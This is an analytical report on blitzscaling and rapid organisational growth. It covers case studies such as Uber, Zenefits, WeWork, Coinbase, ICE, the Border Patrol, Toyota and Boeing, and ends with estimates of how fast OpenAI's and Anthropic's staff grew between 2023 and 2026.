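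**unit cost = initial unit cost × 0.7ᵈ**

The second loop is word of mouth, in which people who own the product persuade others to buy it. Sales rise quickly at first, but the loop slows when few people are left to persuade. Sales then peak and fall, until the firms are mostly selling replacements.

An aggressive firm cuts its prices and tries to get at least 80% of the market. A conservative firm aims for half, and accepts less if it expects the industry to have too much capacity. The table shows a firm's total profit in billions of dollars, with later profits discounted to present value.

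| Strategies | Fast market, capacity adjusts at once | Slow market, capacity lags | Fast market, capacity lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm aggressive, rival conservative | 9.4 | 4.8 | −1.7 |
| Both conservative | 7.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Firm conservative, rival aggressive | 4.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Both aggressive | 6.5 | −7.0 | −19.7 |

If firms can change capacity instantly, being aggressive pays better whatever the rival does. But capacity usually takes time to build, and in the other two columns it adjusts with an average lag of a year. The firms therefore have to forecast demand, and they assume that recent growth will continue.

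Suppose demand has doubled from 10 million to 20 million units in a year, and two firms both forecast 40 million for the next year. The aggressive firm builds capacity for 32 million, and its cautious rival for the other 8 million. If demand then stays at 20 million and they keep those market shares, half of each firm's capacity is idle, but the aggressive firm is paying for four times as much idle capacity.

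In the fast market, sales peak after about six years and the aggressive firm is soon using less than half its capacity. The learning curve eventually brings the firm's unit costs 57% below its rival's, but it still loses money overall because the idle capacity costs more than the advantage is worth.

In the slow market, by contrast, being aggressive pays only if the rival is conservative. If both firms are aggressive, each loses $7 billion, so a firm facing an aggressive rival would do better to be conservative and earn $0.9 billion. This is a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down. Sterman and colleagues call it a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game aggression would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

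In Sterman and colleagues' model, growth becomes too fast for the aggressive strategy when the strength of word of mouth passes about 1.3. That threshold rises to 1.9 if firms can adjust capacity in six months instead of a year. The effect of the learning curve is less clear. Sterman and colleagues write that a stronger curve makes aggression riskier because falling prices speed up the boom, but in their listed results, the strongest curve has the highest threshold.

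Better forecasts would help, but they are hard to make. Sterman and colleagues cite a test of ten forecasting models for durable goods in which errors averaged more than 40%. In an earlier experiment, people managing a simulated product kept failing to foresee the peak in sales, even after a lot of practice.

Their real example is JDS Uniphase, a fibre-optic equipment maker that expanded rapidly in the late 1990s. When demand collapsed, it cut more than 23,000 jobs, or 81% of its staff. It lost about $60 billion between 2001 and 2003.

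Employees are capacity too, since a firm has to recruit and train them before the work arrives. A firm can usually lay off people faster than it can get rid of a factory, so overhiring may be easier to correct. But the model leaves out mentoring and norms, which would add to the downsides of growing fast.

Some of the model's other assumptions may make aggression look worse than it is. The model includes a learning curve but no network effects, the pool of possible customers never grows, and firms can't reuse spare capacity for their next product. Other assumptions make aggression look better, since no firm goes bankrupt, copies its rival's know-how or misjudges the rival's plans for long. The model can therefore show that a firm may lose money despite an advantage from size, but not how often this happens.

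### Did blitzscaling make the winners win?

O'Reilly calls blitzscaling "survivorship bias masquerading as a strategy". Survivorship bias is the mistake of studying only the winners, which can make a risky method look reliable. He also doubts that the famous winners blitzscaled. Google raised only $36 million before its stock market listing and was already very profitable. Sidecar, the ride-hailing company that pioneered rides in ordinary people's cars, raised almost the same amount and went out of business. He thinks companies like Google grew fast because they had excellent products and business models, and that their growth was more a result of their success than its cause.

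Hoffman and Yeh reply that they agree about business models and that their book has a chapter on designing them. They reject the idea that blitzscaling means buying customers at a loss. They cite Sidecar to support their own case. Its founder had a patent, a strong record and well-known investors, but the company lost to Uber and Lyft, which grew faster.

The Sidecar example suggests that a company can be too slow, but part of their reply has the problem O'Reilly complained about. They compare five companies O'Reilly admires, which had under 8,000 employees and a combined value of about $30 billion, to Amazon, which had 613,000 employees and was worth about $800 billion. Amazon is one of the most successful companies in history, so a fair comparison would also include the companies that tried to grow like it and failed. Lee and Kim's finding about early scalers is therefore better evidence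 than any list of successful companies.

O'Reilly also argues that investors created ride-hailing's two dominant firms by choosing which companies to fund so heavily, before either firm had a sustainable business. Hoffman and Yeh answer that the market determines whether there is room for only one or two winners. They point out that Netscape and Microsoft both wanted to dominate web servers, and neither managed it for long. This is a good argument against blitzscaling in the wrong market, but it is less helpful to a founder, who may have to decide before anyone knows what kind of market it is.

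### Who pays for the growth?

Blitzscaling can pay off for some people and not others. O'Reilly notes that 76% of companies that went public in the US in 2017 had no profits, so early investors could sell their shares and leave new shareholders with the risk. He also worries about drivers, and about sound but slower-growing companies that can't get funding.

Hoffman and Yeh emphasise the gains to customers. They cite an estimate by economists from Uber and two universities that Uber gave American consumers nearly $7 billion in benefits in 2015. Uber's operating loss that year was only $1.3 billion, so subsidies alone can't explain those benefits. But the estimate covers only customers, and leaves out what taxi drivers and taxi companies lost.

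Legal scholars Wansley and Weinstein (2023) argue in *Venture Predation* that some start-ups use investors' money to violate the spirit of competition law. In ordinary predatory pricing, a company sells below cost until its rivals leave, then raises prices to recover its losses. In what they call venture predation, founders and early investors can profit without waiting for that, by selling their shares to people who believe the company will eventually recover its losses.

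Wansley and Weinstein say this is what happened at Uber, which had operating losses of about $12 billion from 2014 to 2018. Benchmark, a venture capital firm that put $9 million into an early funding round, made about $5.8 billion. Uber didn't report an operating profit until 2023. American courts require a plaintiff to show that the company was likely to recover its losses, which Wansley and Weinstein say makes such cases almost impossible to win. They would prefer to drop that requirement. Failing that, they would let plaintiffs satisfy it by showing that investors bought shares because they expected the losses to be recovered.

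Their account also casts doubt on whether ride-hailing met Hoffman and Yeh's condition of a lasting advantage. Drivers and passengers could easily use both Uber and Lyft, and Uber's share of the American market fell from over 90% in early 2015 to about 75% in 2023. Uber still had a large lead, but it had to keep spending money to defend it.

In their reply to O'Reilly, Hoffman and Yeh accept temporary losses as a way to become profitable, and say that responsible blitzscalers must eventually build businesses that benefit drivers and cities as well as shareholders. Early investors don't need a company to meet that standard to make money.

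A company can also buy growth with low prices without hiring many people. Wansley and Weinstein describe Uber's payroll as modest for the money it raised, much of which went to cheaper rides and driver bonuses. Their criticism would therefore apply even if a company trained all its new employees perfectly.

### Damage inside the company

Penrose's theory suggests another objection, that a company may add customers or computers much faster than it adds capable managers, and this mismatch can damage the organisation even while sales are rising. An IE University article about Uber cites a survey in which 55% of executives said revenue growing faster than talent was a problem. The same research found that accountability weakened as expanding companies became more complex.

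Kuratko, Holt and Neubert (2020), in *Blitzscaling: The good, the bad, and the ugly*, sort examples of the strategy into successes, failures and extreme ethical compromises. Separating failure from misconduct is useful because a company can win its market and still treat people badly. They still think new companies can use blitzscaling well if they learn from these cases.

Hoffman and Yeh would agree that the damage happens, since in their own example, Oracle's organisation fell behind its sales. They think a company can repair the damage while it keeps growing. That depends on how quickly the damage appears and whether anyone has time to repair it.

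### Four companies that grew fast

Uber, Zenefits, WeWork and Coinbase all grew quickly and ran into trouble. They are famous partly because things went wrong, so they can't show how common such trouble is. They are more useful for seeing what hiring speed does and doesn't explain.

Uber had about 12,000 employees in mid-2017. That February, after the engineer Susan Fowler described sexual harassment and discrimination at the company, Uber hired former US attorney general Eric Holder and his law firm, Covington, to investigate. Covington searched databases holding more than 3 million documents and arranged anonymous online focus groups with employees. Uber's board adopted all of the firm's recommendations in June. Business Insider's *Here's the 13-page report that's shaking up Uber's culture* reports that a separate law firm had looked into 215 claims of harassment and other misconduct, and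 that Uber fired more than 20 people.

Hiring speed may explain some of this. In its *Statement on Covington & Burling Recommendations* (2017), Uber promised to establish "processes and systems" to prevent the same mistakes, and a company that had grown more slowly would have had more time to build them. But the recommendations put much of the responsibility on Uber's leaders. Holder advised the company to reassign some duties of its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, and to punish proven harassment even by a "high performer", according to Fortune (2017). According to Tech.co, Uber also planned to drop official values such as "Always Be Hustlin'", which Holder found people had used to excuse bad behaviour.

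Newcomers at Uber may therefore have learned its norms well, and the norms were the problem. Slower hiring would not have fixed that. Uber also kept growing when it changed its leaders and rules. It had 22,263 employees at the end of 2018, according to its 2019 prospectus, so its headcount had grown roughly 50% a year since mid-2017.

The Zenefits case is more closely connected to hiring speed. The company gave small businesses free personnel software and earned commissions by selling them health insurance. Its staff grew from about 15 in 2013 to roughly 500 at the start of 2015 and 1,600 by the end of that year. Insurance sellers need a licence, and California required trainees to spend 52 hours on a course before getting one. Parker Conrad, the chief executive, wrote a program that let trainees stay logged in to the course without doing the work. In 2016 the California Department of Insurance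 fined Zenefits $7 million for unlicensed selling and for evading the training requirement, but suspended half the fine on condition that the company obey the law.

Fast hiring gave Zenefits a motive to cut corners because it needed hundreds of licensed people at once. But the licensing course took only 52 hours, or six to seven working days, and the company could have tripled its staff and still let everyone finish it. The more direct causes were therefore aggressive sales targets and a chief executive who helped people evade the rules.

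WeWork rented offices on long leases, furnished them and let them out for short periods. By June 2019 it had about 12,500 employees. Its prospectus that August reported revenue of about $440 million in 2016, $890 million in 2017 and $1.8 billion in 2018. Wansley and Weinstein, citing the same document, report losses of $396 million, $932 million and $1.69 billion in those years. WeWork's losses therefore grew about as fast as its revenue, and it lost roughly a dollar for every dollar of revenue each year.

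WeWork's main problem was its business model. It had weak network effects, customers could easily leave, and each new group of tenants needed more floor space. Rapid growth increased its losses and committed it to more leases, but slower hiring wouldn't have made its desks profitable. In Chicago Booth's *Is There a Culture Problem among Startups?*, the finance professor Steve Kaplan similarly observes that Uber's business carried on without its founder, whereas WeWork didn't have much of a business. WeWork abandoned its planned listing in September 2019 and cut about 2,400 jobs two months later. Benchmark still made 15 times its money by selling shares before the collapse, while SoftBank, a later investor, lost most of the more than $20 billion it had invested or lent.

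Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is the clearest case of a company hiring too many people too soon. It had 1,249 employees at the end of 2020 and 3,730 at the end of 2021, according to its annual reports. It had about 6,100 in June 2022, when its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced in a letter to staff that it would cut 18% of them. At least about four in five employees had joined within the previous 18 months. Armstrong wrote that the company had grown too quickly during the cryptocurrency boom and hired too many people.

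Coinbase hired for a market it expected to keep growing, and then cryptocurrency prices fell, which is close to what happens in Sterman and colleagues' model. The mistake was partly the size of the workforce, because 6,100 people would have been too many after the crash even if Coinbase had hired them over ten years. But a company that hired more slowly would probably have had fewer employees when the crash came. Armstrong's letter is better evidence that Coinbase misjudged demand than that it failed to train newcomers.

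### Do frontier AI companies meet the conditions?

Frontier AI labs meet some of Hoffman and Yeh's conditions. Their potential market includes most work done on a computer. They can reach customers over the internet, and Google can also add AI to products people already use. The wide use of the labs' products suggests that at least some of them have product-market fit.

Gross margins are less certain. Another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but an AI company must pay for computing power for every answer. It also has to keep paying to train better models, because customers may leave if it falls behind. Hoffman and Yeh accept that a company may charge less than it could for a while, so a lab with low margins now might still qualify if it could raise prices later without losing its customers.

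That makes a lasting advantage the most doubtful condition. A chatbot doesn't become much more useful because a neighbour uses it too, and many customers can switch between models or use several, as passengers did with Uber and Lyft. Labs may have other advantages from size, such as more money for computing power and more appeal to researchers. If AI speeds up the research that produces the next model, even a small lead could grow. But fast growth doesn't guarantee any of this. In June 2026 Hoffman called xAI's work on foundation models a "complete train wreck" and said it was on its third restart, Fortune (2026) reports. (As an early investor in OpenAI, he isn't a neutral judge.)

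Sterman and colleagues' model gives further reasons for caution. Large data centres often take longer to build than the year the model allows, and several labs are growing aggressively at once, which leads to the biggest losses in the model. But AI companies can use the same computers for their next AI model, and people keep finding new uses for AI, so overbuilding may do less damage than it did to the firms in the simulation. The advice to stop growing aggressively once rivals can't catch up is hard to apply when several of them have plenty of money.

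Hoffman writes in *Theranos* that if a product's risks are deadly or could damage a whole system, a company needs answers to them "often before you deploy, and always before you scale". Leaders of several frontier labs have said that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. By Hoffman's standard, these labs should know how to prevent one before they scale, even if every commercial condition favours speed.

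## What happened when organisations with safety duties hired very fast?

A start-up that fails mostly hurts its own investors and staff, but a police force or a manufacturer can hurt outsiders and keep operating, so survival rates don't measure that harm. Auditors, accident investigators and journalists have examined several such organisations after periods of fast hiring or expansion. They found good evidence that haste can weaken screening and training, but much weaker evidence that it caused the harm that followed.

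### The US Border Patrol

The US Border Patrol guards the land between official border crossings. It is part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which also employs the officers at the crossings. In the mid-2000s, its recruiters advertised during Dallas Cowboys games and sponsored bull-riding contests. The patrol added almost 8,000 agents between 2006 and 2009, bringing its total to more than 20,000, according to the Associated Press story *Corruption at US border agency led to lie detectors* (CFJC Today, 2017). That is about 18% growth a year, which is slow by the standards of blitzscaling.

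NM Political Report (2016) reported that the agency had admitted to putting quantity over quality in some cases. Defense One (2018) described an "extraordinary spike in misconduct" alongside the hiring surge, and the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, made a similar claim in *Spike in Corruption Followed Last Hiring Surge at CBP and ICE*. Hurried hiring can let unsuitable people through because investigators have less time to check each applicant. Officials also feared that drug traffickers were trying to get their own people hired.

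The most useful figures come from *Border Security* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. From fiscal year 2005 to 2012, 144 current or former employees of US Customs and Border Protection were arrested or indicted for corruption, such as smuggling drugs. There were also 2,170 arrests for misconduct such as domestic violence or drunk driving.

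The table compares hiring with allegations of wrongdoing. It uses GAO's headcounts and allegation counts, which *Border Patrol Termination Rates* (Nowrasteh, 2017) reprints. The newcomer share covers only the south-west border, where CBP sent most of its recruits, while the other columns cover the whole country.

| Fiscal year | Border agents and crossing officers | Newcomer share, south-west border | Allegations per 100 agents and officers |
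|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 33,377 | 26% | 13.0 |
| 2008 | 37,275 | 24% | 12.0 |
| 2009 | 41,458 | 22% | 12.9 |
| 2010 | 41,245 | 5% | 13.9 |
| 2011 | 42,026 | 8% | 13.7 |

The number of allegations rose, but mostly because there were more agents and officers. The rate rose only from 13 to 13.9 per 100. By 2010, recruits from the previous three years probably made up about a third of all agents and officers, so if they had drawn twice as many allegations per person as their colleagues, the rate should have reached about 17.

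This is fairly good evidence against a large rise in ordinary misconduct, but serious wrongdoing could have risen without showing up in these figures. The allegations include lost badges, and corruption cases averaged only 18 a year, so they could have doubled without noticeably changing the last column. Many cases may also have gone undetected. James Tomsheck, who became CBP's head of internal affairs in 2006, later said that a "conservative" estimate was that 5% of the Border Patrol, or about 1,000 agents, was corrupt.

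Nowrasteh, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, studied the rate at which the Border Patrol fired agents for misconduct or poor performance. The rate rose 2.4-fold between 2006 and 2008, while the number of agents rose by 41%. But the firing rate also almost doubled among officers at border crossings, whose numbers grew by only 9.7%. Nowrasteh infers that fast hiring was probably not responsible, and suggests weak oversight as another explanation. A reorganisation in 2003 had left Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, with no internal affairs investigators. By 2015 it had 218 for about 60,000 employees.

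The crossing officers are a useful but imperfect comparison group. GAO reports that their service had a hiring surge too, so it may have had many newcomers even though its total size barely changed. Firing rates are also an imprecise measure of harm because they include recruits who fail to qualify for a permanent job. A large intake could therefore raise the rate even if the agency was properly removing unsuitable recruits.

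A CBP advisory panel reported in 2015 that its corruption arrests per employee "far exceed" those at other federal law enforcement agencies, according to Defense One. But smugglers can offer border agents bribes, so the agents' arrest rate might be higher even if the Border Patrol had grown slowly.

All these figures count incidents by the year they happened, not by the year CBP hired the person involved, so they can't show whether agents hired during the surge behaved worse than those hired earlier. GAO also found that CBP kept no data on which of its screening tools had exposed unsuitable applicants, which makes it hard to tell what hurried screening missed. Congress required a lie-detector test for every applicant starting in January 2013, after the surge had ended.

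### Washington's police recruits of 1989–90

The Washington, D.C., police force hired about 1,500 people in 1989 and 1990, according to Carlson (2014), a newspaper columnist. They included Cathy Lanier, who later became chief. The force's net growth is less clear, because some recruits may have replaced officers who left.

The Washington Post examined the results in a 1994 series about hurried hiring. In a summary, IRE, an association of investigative reporters, wrote that these recruits made up a third of the officers on the street, "yet half of them had been arrested". It seems more likely that the recruits made up half of the officers arrested, since the literal reading would mean that hundreds of recruits had been arrested within five years. If so, they were about twice as likely as other officers to have been arrested, because a third of the force accounted for as many of those arrested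 as the other two thirds.

A twofold difference would be substantial, but the officers used for comparison were mostly older and had kept their jobs longer. New officers might get into more trouble regardless of how quickly they were hired. A fairer test would compare these recruits with an earlier, smaller intake over that intake's first five years.

Training may also have been a problem. The Washington Post's *District Police Lead Nation in Shootings* found that, relative to population, fatal shootings by police in the 1990s were more common in Washington than in any other big American city, and blamed inadequate training and a lack of supervision. But a rate per resident doesn't account for how often officers faced armed people, and the figures cover the whole force, so they can't show how much the recruits of 1989–90 contributed.

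Some questions about the academy predated the surge. *D.C. Government* (1990), a government report listed in the NCJRS Virtual Library, covered recruit training from August 1982 to early 1990. It examined changes in academic requirements and how often senior officials overturned recommendations to dismiss recruits. If officials overrule trainers to fill vacancies, even a full-length course no longer screens out unsuitable recruits.

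A committee that investigated the department in 1998 put more blame on its management. It found chronic mismanagement rather than widespread corruption, and referred 65 cases of individual misconduct to other authorities, The Common Denominator reported. About a third involved lieutenants or more senior officers. Few people hired in 1989–90 would have reached that rank by then, so many of these officers had probably joined before the surge. Poor managers could also have made the hiring worse, so both explanations may be right.

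### ICE cuts its training

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people who have no right to be in the country. It grew by at least 120% in six months, from 10,000 to more than 22,000 agents, according to the Center for American Progress, a progressive advocacy group that opposes many of the agency's policies. Even if nobody left, about 55% of the agents would have been there for six months or less.

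In December 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, reported on the training of deportation officers hired between August 2025 and July 2026. The table lists the training changes described by the Associated Press in *Trump’s ICE hiring surge came with steep cuts to officer training* (MPR News, 2026).

| Type of recruit | Training before the surge | Training during the surge |
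|---|---|---|
| New to law enforcement | 543 hours over 72 days | 297 hours over 42 days |
| Experienced in law enforcement | 29 days in person | An online course, which most finished in under 10 days |

ICE cut instruction for new recruits by 45%, including time on firearms, the use of force and the limits of their legal powers. Their training took fewer days, with slightly fewer hours of instruction per day. Experienced recruits could retake the online exams as often as they needed. One passed on the 32nd attempt, and five people finished the whole course in under two hours.

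Cutting the course from 72 days to 42 lets the same classrooms handle about 1.7 times as many recruits a year, which would help ICE meet its target of 12,000 new officers. The inspector general found no sign that ICE had analysed the effects before making the cuts. ICE accepted the recommendations, which include extra training for officers who took the shortened course.

The department had earlier denied any reduction in training. After Ryan Schwank, a former ICE instructor, told Congress about the cuts, the Washington Post obtained records that supported his account. The records showed that ICE had cut about 240 hours of training, mostly in August 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A memo from Senator Blumenthal's office compared the course outlines from July 2025 and February 2026, and a class that simulated the use of force appeared to be missing from the later one.

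Screening suffered too. The official in charge of background checks warned in 2025 that ICE was making final job offers before it had taken fingerprints or verified identities, according to an Associated Press story in The Journal. *Trump’s Push to Hire 12,000 ICE Officers ‘Weakened Readiness’* (Hanson, 2026) summarises a later review in which reporters searched public records on more than 40 new officers. They found that some had started work before their checks were complete, and that some had debts, court cases or troubled work histories. A search of about 40 recruits can't establish how common these problems were among 12,000.

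In July 2026 an ICE agent shot dead a Colombian immigrant, Johan Sebastián Durán Guerrero, in Maine. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an ex-wife of an agent hired during the surge had identified him as the shooter. In a 2019 court filing, one of the agent's two ex-wives had accused him of breaking down her door and destroying her belongings. If he was the shooter, a more careful background check might have raised questions about hiring him. But one case can't show that surge recruits are more dangerous than other officers.

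In 2025, Senator Dick Durbin predicted more misconduct, comparing ICE's plans to the Border Patrol surge, according to *ICE struggles to vet recruits amid US immigration enforcement push* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star. So far, most of the evidence is about how ICE prepared its officers, not what they did afterwards. A good test would compare complaints and injuries per arrest between officers who took the old course and those who took the short one.

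Policy is another possible cause of any increase in harm. ICE arrested and deported more people in the last fiscal year than in any other year, so there were more chances for harm. The Center for American Progress also accuses ICE of telling officers to enter homes without a warrant. Even well-trained officers will do harm if they obey an unlawful order.

ICE could have kept the longer course and deployed fewer officers in the first months. The hiring target made that choice unattractive, so growth probably contributed to the training cuts, but it didn't make them inevitable.

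### Toyota's recalls

In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars after reports of unintended acceleration. Its president, Akio Toyoda, testified to Congress in February 2010. He said the company had always put safety first, quality second and volume third, but that these priorities "became confused". He said Toyota had pursued growth faster than it could "develop our people and our organization" (Toyoda, 2010, *Prepared Testimony of Akio Toyoda*).

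Toyoda's account sounds a lot like the Penrose effect, and he had inside knowledge. But he gave no growth rate and was talking about the expansion of the business, not hiring specifically. He had also become president only the previous June, so much of the growth he criticised happened under other people.

Engineers from NASA and the federal road safety agency spent ten months looking for an electronic fault that could cause dangerous acceleration and found none, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced. The known defects were mechanical. Some accelerator pedals stuck, and floor mats could trap others.

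New assembly workers are an unlikely cause, because experienced workers would have fitted the same badly designed pedal. If growth contributed, it was probably by leaving designers and managers less time to find problems or act on complaints. Toyoda said the company had become less able to stop and think.

The Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts appointed by Toyota, thought the root causes "go beyond the issue of growth" (*A Road Forward*, 2011). The panel criticised the company for keeping too many decisions in Japan. It also wanted Toyota to respond as well to outside criticism as to problems its own staff found, and to stop treating safety as merely a part of quality.

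These habits could delay a recall at any growth rate. Centralised decisions may also become harder to manage as a company sells cars in more countries, however fast it expands. The panel didn't compare Toyota with a similar carmaker that had grown more slowly, so it is hard to say how much fast growth added to the problem.

### Boeing's missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 at about 14,800 feet. It was a door plug, which fills a doorway that the airline doesn't use. The crew landed safely and eight people had minor injuries.

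The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reported in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that four bolts were missing from a door plug before Boeing delivered the plane. Boeing staff had opened the plug in September 2023 so that contractors could replace damaged rivets, and someone closed it without putting the bolts back. Nobody had created a removal record, which would have prompted inspectors to check the plug.

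After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, Boeing cut production and stopped replacing people who left. Many older workers left during the pandemic. In 2022 Boeing began hiring heavily to raise production again, and many recruits had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme told investigators that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over a decade from nearly half to between 25 and 30%.

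The accident is an imperfect example of fast growth because Boeing was hiring partly to replace workers it had lost, including many of the veterans who could have taught the newcomers. The NTSB also gives no headcount growth rate.

Boeing's 24-person door team relied heavily on one man with about 25 years' experience of 737 doors. He was on leave when the door plug was opened and closed. Investigators interviewed four of his colleagues, and none had ever opened one. All four had worked on 737 doors for less than two years, although one had been at the company for 15.

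New members of the team learned by shadowing others. Boeing had no list of tasks for them to master and kept no record of what each person had learned. Shadowing can work for jobs that come up every day, but the factory had opened plugs on only six planes between the start of 2022 and the accident plane's production, even though it was building at least 30 planes a month by the end of that period. A newcomer could work there for a year without seeing a plug opened. More mentors alone wouldn't have helped much, because the team would still have had to wait for a plug that needed opening or practise the task deliberately. This illustrates Dierickx and Cool's point that some learning takes time.

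But inexperience doesn't explain everything. Boeing's production workers had taken a course on removal records, and every member of the door team whom investigators interviewed had created one before. The written instructions were confusing, and Boeing had been revising them since 2013, long before the hiring of 2022, without solving the problem. Only the door team was allowed to close a plug, yet none of its members were on duty when someone closed this one.

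Workers also told investigators that they felt pressure to work too fast and had to do jobs they weren't qualified for, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing, recorded 68 possible violations at the factory in the year to September 2023. None involved the instructions for removing parts, even though the FAA knew about earlier problems with them. The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause, and the FAA's weak supervision as a contributing one.

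It is hard to tell whether mistakes of this kind had become more common. A search of Boeing's records found 62 earlier occasions, on 28 planes, when workers had opened or removed a plug, all with the right documents. But the search would have missed any opening that nobody documented. The missing record for the Alaska Airlines plane was discovered only because of the accident.

Boeing had a chance to notice the risk. Before it raised production, it checked whether it had enough workers and parts, but it didn't assess what would happen if many of those workers were new. By early 2023, months before the plug was opened in September, experienced employees were reporting that newer ones needed more training.

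### Has any organisation grown fast without such harm?

None of these organisations is a clear example of hiring quickly and staying safe, but others may exist. Official inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong, so an organisation that did both may never be investigated.

The Border Patrol and the officers at the crossings come closest to a counterexample, because allegations per head barely rose as their numbers grew. Moderate growth may be the reason. Even in the busiest year for hiring, the south-west border had nearly three longer-serving people for every newcomer, whereas ICE had fewer than one. Universal lie-detector tests can't be the reason, since they came later. The counterexample is only partial, because corruption could have increased even though the rate of allegations held steady.

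The NTSB thinks a fairly inexperienced workforce can meet safety standards if it has thorough training, clear instructions and effective oversight. This is a judgement rather than a finding about a company that managed it, but it fits the Boeing case, where all three were lacking. The NTSB recommended a list of tasks that each worker must master, with a way to grade their progress and permanent records of the results.

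Boeing has also hired and built planes more carefully since the accident. It introduced more training for new employees, and by June 2025 had only recently returned to its planned rate of 38 planes a month, according to WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*. Its engineers redesigned the door plug so that removed bolts would hang in plain view on cords attached to the frame or the plug. Extra catches would hold the plug in place even without the bolts, and workers wouldn't be able to fit the wall panel over it until the catches were closed. The redesign would make it much harder for a newcomer who had never seen a door plug to make the same mistake.

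## How fast did frontier AI labs grow between 2022 and 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much faster than the Border Patrol did in its hiring surge, and for longer. Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, equivalent to tripling every year. OpenAI grew from 375 in February 2023 to about 4,500 in March 2026, equivalent to multiplying its staff by about 2.2 every year.

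### How reliable are the headcounts?

Anthropic's latest figure, reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), is the most reliable because it comes from the prospectus the company filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so they have good reason to count carefully.

The earlier figures are rougher. The Information published counts for both labs in late 2023, after reporting on who ran Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the 2024 figures from memory in an interview and asked not to be quoted on the exact numbers (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Two of the OpenAI figures come from *Reflections on OpenAI* by Calvin French-Owen (2025), who had just left the company after about a year. The most recent OpenAI figure comes from two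 unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, according to *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026).

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies, warns that a newly reported headcount may be months old. This may have happened with Anthropic. In February 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gave a figure of 2,500 without a source. When Fortune updated the article in June, it changed the company's valuation but kept the 2,500. If both figures were right, Anthropic stopped growing for three months and then more than doubled in the next four. More likely, the June figure was out of date, and the February one may have been too.

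| Lab | Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | The Information |
| Anthropic | About August 2024 | 800 | Amodei, on the Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Anthropic | November 2024 | 900–950 | Amodei, on the Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | 2,500 | Quiroz-Gutierrez, no source given |
| Anthropic | End of September 2026 | 5,300 | Prospectus, via Nolan |
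| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | The Information |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | A little over 1,000 | French-Owen |
| OpenAI | Mid-2025 | Over 3,000 | French-Owen |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | Unnamed insiders, via Tetley |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 | About 8,000 (planned) | Unnamed insiders, via Tetley |

### How many of their people are new?

The next table converts these counts into yearly growth rates. The last two columns show what would happen if each rate lasted a full year and 10% of the original staff left.

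| Lab and period | Growth per year | Newcomer share | Newcomers per longer-serving employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 250% | 74% | 2.9 |
| Anthropic, January to November 2024 | 260% | 75% | 3.0 |
| Anthropic, November 2024 to February 2026 | 120% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, February to September 2026 | 260% | 75% | 3.0 |
| OpenAI, February 2023 to May 2024 | 120% | 59% | 1.4 |
| OpenAI, May 2024 to mid-2025 | 200% | 70% | 2.3 |
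| OpenAI, mid-2025 to March 2026 | 60% | 44% | 0.8 |
| OpenAI, March to December 2026 (planned) | 110% | 57% | 1.3 |

Growth rates for short periods are the least certain. If Anthropic's 2,500 was really its headcount at the end of 2025, it grew at about 170% a year in 2026 instead of 260%. But most of its staff were new either way. If it had no more than 2,500 people in February, at least 2,800 (53%) of the 5,300 it had in September had joined since then.

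The share who joined within the full twelve months must be higher. If Anthropic grew at an even pace between November 2024 and February 2026, it had about 1,900 employees in September 2025. If 10% of them left over the next year, about 68% of employees in September 2026 would be newcomers.

French-Owen's experience at OpenAI gives a rough check on the assumption that 10% leave. After a year in which the company roughly tripled, he was in the top 30% of staff by length of service. If nobody had left, the people who were there before him would have made up a third of the company. They made up about 30%, so about 10% of them must have left. His numbers are rounded, so the true rate could easily be 5% or 15%, but the assumption seems reasonable for OpenAI in that year.

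Anthropic might lose more than 10% of its employees. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many employees joined because of its safety mission, and that morale could fall and people could leave if they feel the company isn't living up to its values. If 20% left, the newcomer share would rise only from 68% to 71%. But the people who left might be the ones who cared most about safety, which the formula doesn't take into account.

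Amodei said in November 2024 that Anthropic had cut back hiring "a lot" because he saw about 1,000 employees as a turning point, after which the company should grow more carefully. Even at the slower pace, it grew from 800 people to between 900 and 950 in three months, equivalent to 60 to 100% a year. By 2026 Anthropic was growing about as fast as it had before the slowdown.

OpenAI's growth also slowed, but its plan for 2026 would speed it up again. To go from 4,500 people in March to 8,000 by the end of December, it would have to add a net of nearly 90 a week. Anthropic added about that many a week between February and September, so the target is achievable, but it is unclear how close OpenAI has come to it.

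### Growth by merger

These growth rates cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Headcounts at Google DeepMind and xAI are harder to interpret because both labs have been through mergers. Google combined its Google Brain research team with DeepMind, a London lab it already owned, in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI merged with SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

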